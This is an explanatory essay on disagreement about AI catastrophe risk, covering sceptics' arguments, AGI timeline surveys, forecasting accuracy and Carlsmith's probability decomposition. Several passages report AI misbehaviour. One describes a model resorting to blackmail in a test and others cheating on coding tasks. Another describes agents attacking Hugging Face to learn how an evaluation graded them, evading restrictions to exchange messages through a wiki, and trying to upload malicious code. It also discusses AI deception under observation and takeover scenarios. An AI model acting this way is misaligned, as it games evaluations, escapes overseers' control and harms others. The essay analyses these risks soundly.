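Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a badly aligned system if it could be controlled. Other sceptics think alignment itself is going fairly well, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, which builds technology to automate work, so a halt to AI development would hurt their business. They acknowledge at the start that critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

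Barnett and colleagues' best objection is to the comparison between training and natural selection. Evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network that produces the behaviour, so developers have much finer control than evolution did. They think upbringing is a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably think so too.

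This weakens the analogy with evolution, but an AI could still learn to behave well only when it expects someone to check, as children also learn to do. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for it. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can do this reliably with a system much cleverer than they are.

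Barnett and colleagues also appeal to experience. OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment. The company released models, saw what went wrong and patched it. Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue because there is a wide range between an AI that is powerless and one that could easily take over. They place Microsoft in that range because nobody could simply switch the company off, but it could not conquer the world. AI systems would pass through the same range, resisting control in some circumstances and failing in others, and developers would learn from the failures.

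The comparison offers limited comfort because Microsoft consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help exterminate their own families, while a large group of AI agents might have no such members. But the point about intermediate stages is good and bears directly on Yudkowsky's claim that the first dangerous failure will also be the last.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from real systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they do not support the theory that AI has alien drives. When someone reposted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers objected. One answered that a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because that person's preferences would conflict with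 other people's. Another argued that some kinds of deception may not appear until systems are very capable, in which case their absence today proves little.

Since then, agents have repeatedly acted outside their authorised scope. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Others used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions on doing so, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. DT Next's 2026 opinion piece *AI hype* argues that such systems are still tools. It claims that the models had no goals of their own, that they found a loophole because OpenAI had optimised them to solve a test, and that the company's security was at fault.

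That is right about who was to blame, but it shows less about the danger. Omohundro's chess robot had only the goal its owner gave it, and a tool that attacks a stranger's computers to complete its task is dangerous wherever its goal came from.

Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that the incidents fit their expectations. They had named reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, as one of the most plausible future risks. Nothing about the attack suggests that the agents wanted anyone dead. But learning from mistakes works only while the mistakes are survivable, and this attack was much more serious than cheating on a coding task.

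### Long chains of reasoning

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. They object that it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that do not exist, and that the resulting theory makes no testable predictions about existing AI systems.

Some arithmetic supports their suspicion of long chains, since an argument can be probably false even when each step is probably true. If an argument for catastrophe has six independent steps, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With ten steps it falls to about 11%.

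However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps is only valid if catastrophe requires every step, and there may be several routes to it. The sceptics' case for slow change also depends on several things happening together. Companies must take precautions, defenders must keep up with attackers, and clear warnings must arrive in time. If each of these is 90% likely and they are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one fails. A failure would weaken the case for expecting no catastrophe, though it would not itself be one.

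Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player has an exact model of the deck. Nobody has past cases or an exact model for an AI takeover, so estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then settled whether the asteroid was on course to hit.

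Alexander disagrees that it is acceptable to give such risks a low priority, and the asteroid example seems to me to support his side better than theirs.

When an asteroid had a 2% chance of impact, astronomers kept watching it until they knew whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a goal in itself. But studying an asteroid doesn't change when it arrives, while AI developers may finish their work before researchers resolve the uncertainty.

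In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. This is a reason to distrust detailed stories about how AI takes over, and equally a reason to distrust confident predictions that institutions will adapt in time, because both are predictions about society.

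### The limits of current methods

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, but Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the present approach will stall. He doubts that large language models can ever reach human-level intelligence. He has long argued that learning to predict text does not teach a system how the physical world works, which it needs to know to plan well.

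The opinion piece in DT Next adds a related objection, that the numbers inside a model stay fixed once a company has finished training it. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from the experience, whereas a human burglar would have been better at it the next time.

A model with fixed numbers can still work things out within a single task, so they are less of a handicap than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that language models could already learn from a few examples in their instructions, though only for a limited set of tasks. Progress has not visibly stalled since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had new models by November 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that capabilities were advancing "scary fast". That month, an Anthropic mathematician also announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann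 Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams reported it in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

None of this refutes LeCun, since proving theorems takes no knowledge of the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that benchmarks favour what is easy to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence of whether it could practise law. Still, anyone whose confidence rests on AI being unable to do a particular thing should check every few months whether that is still true.

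Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the nature of some tasks limits how far AI can surpass people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Fast calculation helps in chess, but they think much of politics is unpredictable and that skilled humans already forecast it about as well as anyone could. Their prediction about persuasion is hard to test. Researchers have measured whether a language model could talk people into giving up a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often give to charity willingly. Such an experiment shows little about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

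Alexander objects that there is no reason evolution would have made humans the best possible forecasters. They reply that human ability includes the tools people use, among them AI. This makes their prediction more likely to be right but less reassuring. They acknowledge that in chess, a person with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. If forecasting went the same way, people with AI would still match AI, but only by copying its answers.

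Even if LeCun is right, his objection is mainly about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares limited the claim in their title to superintelligence built with something like current techniques, and if those techniques cannot produce it, the claim will never be tested. Someone could still invent a method that works. The resulting system might be easier or harder to control than today's, and safety research on language models might not apply to it.

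### Near zero, or one in a hundred

Suppose someone is 95% confident that the sceptical arguments are right. Assume there is no risk if they are right, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they are wrong. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. For the risk to be one in a million, the person would have to be 99.9995% confident in the arguments.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim far less confidence than that. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them. He and Kapoor refuse to put a number on the risk. Their arguments can support a much lower figure than MIRI's, but not one near zero, because they have had to revise those arguments within eighteen months.

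A person who settles on 1% may want a lot of safety research and still oppose a treaty like MIRI's. In their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would keep dangerous capabilities scarce for only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones. Governments would need ever harsher controls to keep those capabilities scarce for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

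Being wrong in either direction can do harm. If AI is a normal technology, strict limits on who may build it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if it is not, some measures they favour, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend those measures, and want governments to be ready to change policy.

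## What forecasts say about timing, and how accurate they have been

Published forecasts of when AI will match humans range from the present to the end of the century. Some forecasters survey large numbers of people, and others extrapolate a measurable trend. Much of the difference between forecasts comes from how the questions are worded.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its main question is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the method. Some respondents name the years by which they think this is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened, while others give the probability that it will have happened within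 a set number of years. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. People usually quote the year when the average reaches 50%.

That date has moved earlier with each survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The fourth survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, puts it at 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

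AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, so they were already old when they appeared. It invited 19,874 people, and about a tenth replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Those researchers know the most about the newest systems but also have the most reason to be enthusiastic about them, so it's hard to say whether including more of them would improve the forecast.

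AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will become fully automatable. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This is very odd because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. One explanation is that many researchers have no settled view of either date, and the word "occupation" makes them think of more obstacles. It is less likely that respondents were thinking of priests and other workers whom people want to be human, because AI Impacts tells them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

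If so, neither date deserves much trust on its own. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions from the 2023 survey and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This wide range represents what the researchers said better than any single year does.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute reported the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

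For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post words the test differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

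The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert forecast 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People who repeat "AGI by 2050" usually leave out the assumption behind it. Someone with exactly the median expert's views would put the probability of agreement by 2039 at 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. The same calculation gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so agreement becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate for the panel as a whole, because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

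The institute asks what the panel will think so that it can score the forecasts later, even if people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. But answers to such questions are hard to interpret, and the institute itself misreported those from an earlier wave. That wave described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. The white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario. After Yarrow Bouchard spotted a mistake, the blogger titotal followed it up and showed that the institute had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030.

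The difference can be large. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two cases,

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

She would report 36% while believing 23%. Other panellists probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute has corrected the wording of its paper, but nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

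Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about other panellists, because someone who would call any outcome "rapid" can still give an honest and useful forecast of how everyone else will vote. Karger also said that several pieces of evidence support each of the paper's main findings, and titotal accepts that the error does not undermine the rest of the paper. But the error affected one of the few questions about AI progress in general, the one titotal most wanted answered. The obvious remedy, which titotal recommends, is to ask panellists what they believe as well as how they expect the panel to answer.

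Bouchard also objects to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Panellists who expected less progress than that had no way to say so.

The AGI question in the eighth wave is clearer because it asks for the probability of a majority, but the answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. An expert who thinks colleagues will keep raising their standard for AGI will give a later date than when she expects AGI to exist.

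### Different events, different people

In February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a combined forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours considers the forecast's definition of AGI too strict because its four conditions include general robotic ability, which is lagging behind. An AI that could do most remote jobs might therefore not qualify. It also considers the definition too lax because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI might meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

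Scott Alexander uses a simpler definition in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where AGI is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The main forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecasters | What has to happen | 50% likely by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Portfolio |
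| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | A system meets four conditions, including robotic ability | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
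| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Astral Codex Ten |

Some people think AGI already exists, if it is defined loosely enough. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the earlier disputes about whether current systems qualify.

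Even reviewers of these forecasts can mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) rightly warns that AI Impacts' two questions produced medians more than 69 years apart in 2023. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier to achieve than AI Impacts' definition requires.

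Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, under Metaculus's definition. 80,000 Hours reports that a year later Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters, gave about 28% by 2030 under the same definition. Part of the gap is due to ChatGPT, which appeared between the two forecasts. Samotsvety had also studied AI much more closely. This may have made its members better informed, but people who already think AI is important are more likely to study it closely.

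### Extending a trend

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI systems can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May 2026 METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait in months until systems can do month-long tasks is

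*d* × log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75 × *d*.

If the doubling time is three months, that takes about 17 months, until October 2027. If it is four months, that takes about 23 months, until April 2028, and if it is seven, about 40 months, until September 2029. Seven months is roughly the long-run trend, while three or four is closer to the pace since 2024. Starting from 1.5 hours, the best published figure less than three weeks before METR's update, would add one more doubling.

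LEAP's experts evidently did not expect this trend to continue. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. But getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes only 2.4 doublings. Even if each doubling takes seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in September 2027. A median of 2030 therefore requires a reason to expect progress to slow, though there may be good ones.

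A system that can do month-long software tasks is not necessarily AGI. METR's tasks have clear goals, whereas much professional work involves finding out what the goal should be. A system might also be excellent at programming but mediocre at law, and so fail LEAP's test, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. An 80% success rate may also be too low when each failure wastes a month.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found steadier progress on more ordinary work. The study used more than 6,000 text-based tasks, derived from a US government list of occupations, and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most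 such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. However, success here means "minimally sufficient quality", and the study included only tasks that suit a language model.

The trend may also change. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so it cannot yet reliably measure most of the progress needed to reach a month. Alexander lists obstacles that could slow progress, including a shortage of training data at the top of the human range, the lack of a good way for models to keep learning, and a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. Even after AGI exists, companies would need time to adopt it. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

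Progress could instead speed up if AI systems help to build their successors. The AI Futures Project, directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model this feedback by starting from trends such as METR's and estimating how much AI will accelerate research. Astral Codex Ten calls this some of the best work on the question but says even the modellers have low confidence in it. A company may soon have far more AIs doing research than it has computing power for their experiments, and nobody knows how fast research would go under those conditions.

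Forecasters also disagree about how likely AI progress is to accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects.

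### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but many shorter forecasts have come due. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

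Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the results that AI achieved had been given an average probability of 9.7% by superforecasters and 24.6% by experts. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had thought this 2.3% likely, and experts 8.6%.

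These misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and the four surprises were not independent, since better language models improved all the scores at once. The forecasters were also not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Still, superforecasters were the more mistaken group on AI, which matters to anyone who now relies on them for a late AGI date.

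Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend. Simple rules had an advantage here because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The result is a good reason to compare any short-term AI forecast with the trend, but it is little evidence of whether a trend will last for ten years.

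The institute also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

The same seems to be true of timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the accuracy of people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with that of people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what high scores lead to. For instance, Ege Erdil of Mechanize has argued that AGI is several decades away, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario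 *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of around 2031.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the XPT. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. The forecast was too low, but on a test this small, one lucky model can change the best score a lot.

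AI researchers have a similar record. In 2022, those surveyed by AI Impacts expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024 researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though experts may need several years to validate the proof.

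Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months, which is a surprisingly good record given their interest in exaggerating. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario whose pace many readers thought absurdly fast.

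Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He says he had assumed a pace halfway between the older trend and the faster trend since 2024, but the faster trend continued.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and AI progress is easiest to see on benchmarks. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The record therefore supports earlier dates for AI capabilities more strongly than for a transformed economy.

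### Which forecasts moved in 2026

In the year to February 2026, the 25% and 50% dates in Metaculus's forecast, one of the best known, both moved later by two years. They had been getting earlier for most of the time since 2020, when the median was 50 years away.

By spring, LEAP's panellists expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier. The institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts in 2022, but now gave slightly earlier dates for AGI and for eight-hour tasks.

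The sharpest change came in the autumn, among people who were already worried. In the forecast that Ord examined in March, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts was 2030. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him saying "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." It also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. These people belong to a small circle and read the same evidence, so their alarm counts for less than if they had reached it independently.

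Much of that evidence comes from a report that METR published on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. If that is right and also holds elsewhere, forecasts that extend the older trends will give dates that are too late. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

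## How likely a catastrophe is, and why informed people do not converge

Two people can agree about when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree widely about whether it will end in catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Such an estimate, informally called a P(doom), means little unless one knows which disaster it refers to and by what date.

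### The main estimates

The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in the 2022 XPT, the tournament whose participants underestimated AI progress, also estimated the risk of disaster by 2100. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

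Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. People who rated the risk from AI as high tended to rate the risks from engineered diseases and nuclear war as high too, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

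These experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

The form of the question may matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In the opinion of one of the institute's employees, experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect.

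In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which has the largest sample, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance. Respondents who were asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10%, even though such catastrophes can't be more likely than the broader category that includes them. The gap could arise because different people answered the two questions, but most likely naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

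### Six steps to a catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to make his reasoning explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke one route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% |
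| They have good reasons to build it and use it | 80% |
| A safe version is much harder to make than an unsafe one that still looks attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power against their developers' wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until people permanently lose control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

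or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The steps do not need to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account.

Small changes to the probabilities have a large effect on the answer. Raising each one by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives a product of about 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people can tell whether their own probability for such a step is 40% or 50%, so the result is no more precise than a range of one to fifteen per cent, if these steps are roughly right.

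Yudkowsky objects that this method makes the estimate too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who imagined six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles has shown that he is strong, so his chance at the sixth should be far above 50%. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and they are reluctant to give anything a probability as high as 98%. Someone who divides an argument into enough steps can therefore make almost any conclusion look unlikely.

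Carlsmith's fifth step, which he gives a probability of 40%, is the most exposed to this. It assumes that AI has already done over a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. People in that world are bad at controlling AI, so 40% may be too low. Carlsmith also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the total risk from AI must be at least as high as the product of his probabilities.

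The reply is that a careful forecaster can correct for the bias by asking at each step what the world would look like by then. A forecaster who refuses to divide the argument into steps may make the opposite error, since a vivid story can seem more likely than its parts. AI Impacts' odd result looks like an example. One can also list what must go right for humanity to survive. If six things must go right, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of catastrophe is about 74%. The estimate depends heavily on which list one chooses, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which list is right.

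The steps are more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Suppose a sceptic accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the third and fifth, and puts both of those at 5%. The product falls to 0.08%. Someone who keeps the first two figures but puts each of the last four at 95% gets 42%. These two people agree about when capable AI will arrive and whether companies will use it, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 500.

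### Eight weeks of argument

Participants' views hardly converged during the XPT, although the institute paid them for persuading others. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other topics. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this explanation with an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes this as a technique in which researchers with conflicting models design studies together to test their competing predictions.

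Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and in the XPT all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. The sceptics read the main writings on AI risk. Members of the two groups argued on a private forum and met one to one by video every two weeks, and in these meetings each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

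All participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the start, the median estimate was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

Even this slight convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something about the subject itself, namely how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

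The study's results count against Alexander's explanation. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. Most members of both groups were satisfied with their opponents, though three of the concerned participants were not, and some people still felt misunderstood. Summarising an argument is also only a weak test of understanding it. Still, if the sceptics doubted the case only because they had not heard it, they should have moved more than 0.02 points in 80 hours.

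Rosenberg and Karger (2025) published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It is a small experiment on people the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how often informed people in general change their minds.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. A good crux has a real chance of happening and would shift the estimates noticeably if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these two qualities in a measure called the value of information.

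Let *p* be a person's present probability of catastrophe. Her uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the crux has probability *c*, and she would move to *p*₁ if it happened and *p*₀ if it didn't, the value of information is the amount of uncertainty she expects to lose:

VOI = H(*p*) − [*c* × H(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × H(*p*₀)].

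A concerned participant might put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and think a particular event is 20% likely. If the event happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, must be her present 25%, because someone who expected to become less worried on average should already be less worried. Learning whether the event happens would remove about 5% of her uncertainty, where removing 100% would mean knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For the median concerned participant, the best question on the list was about this informative, and for the median sceptic the best one removed nearly 10%.

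The same rule explains why nobody could find an event that the sceptics would expect to change their estimates much. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to her estimate ever reaching 1%, because her possible future estimates must average 0.1%.

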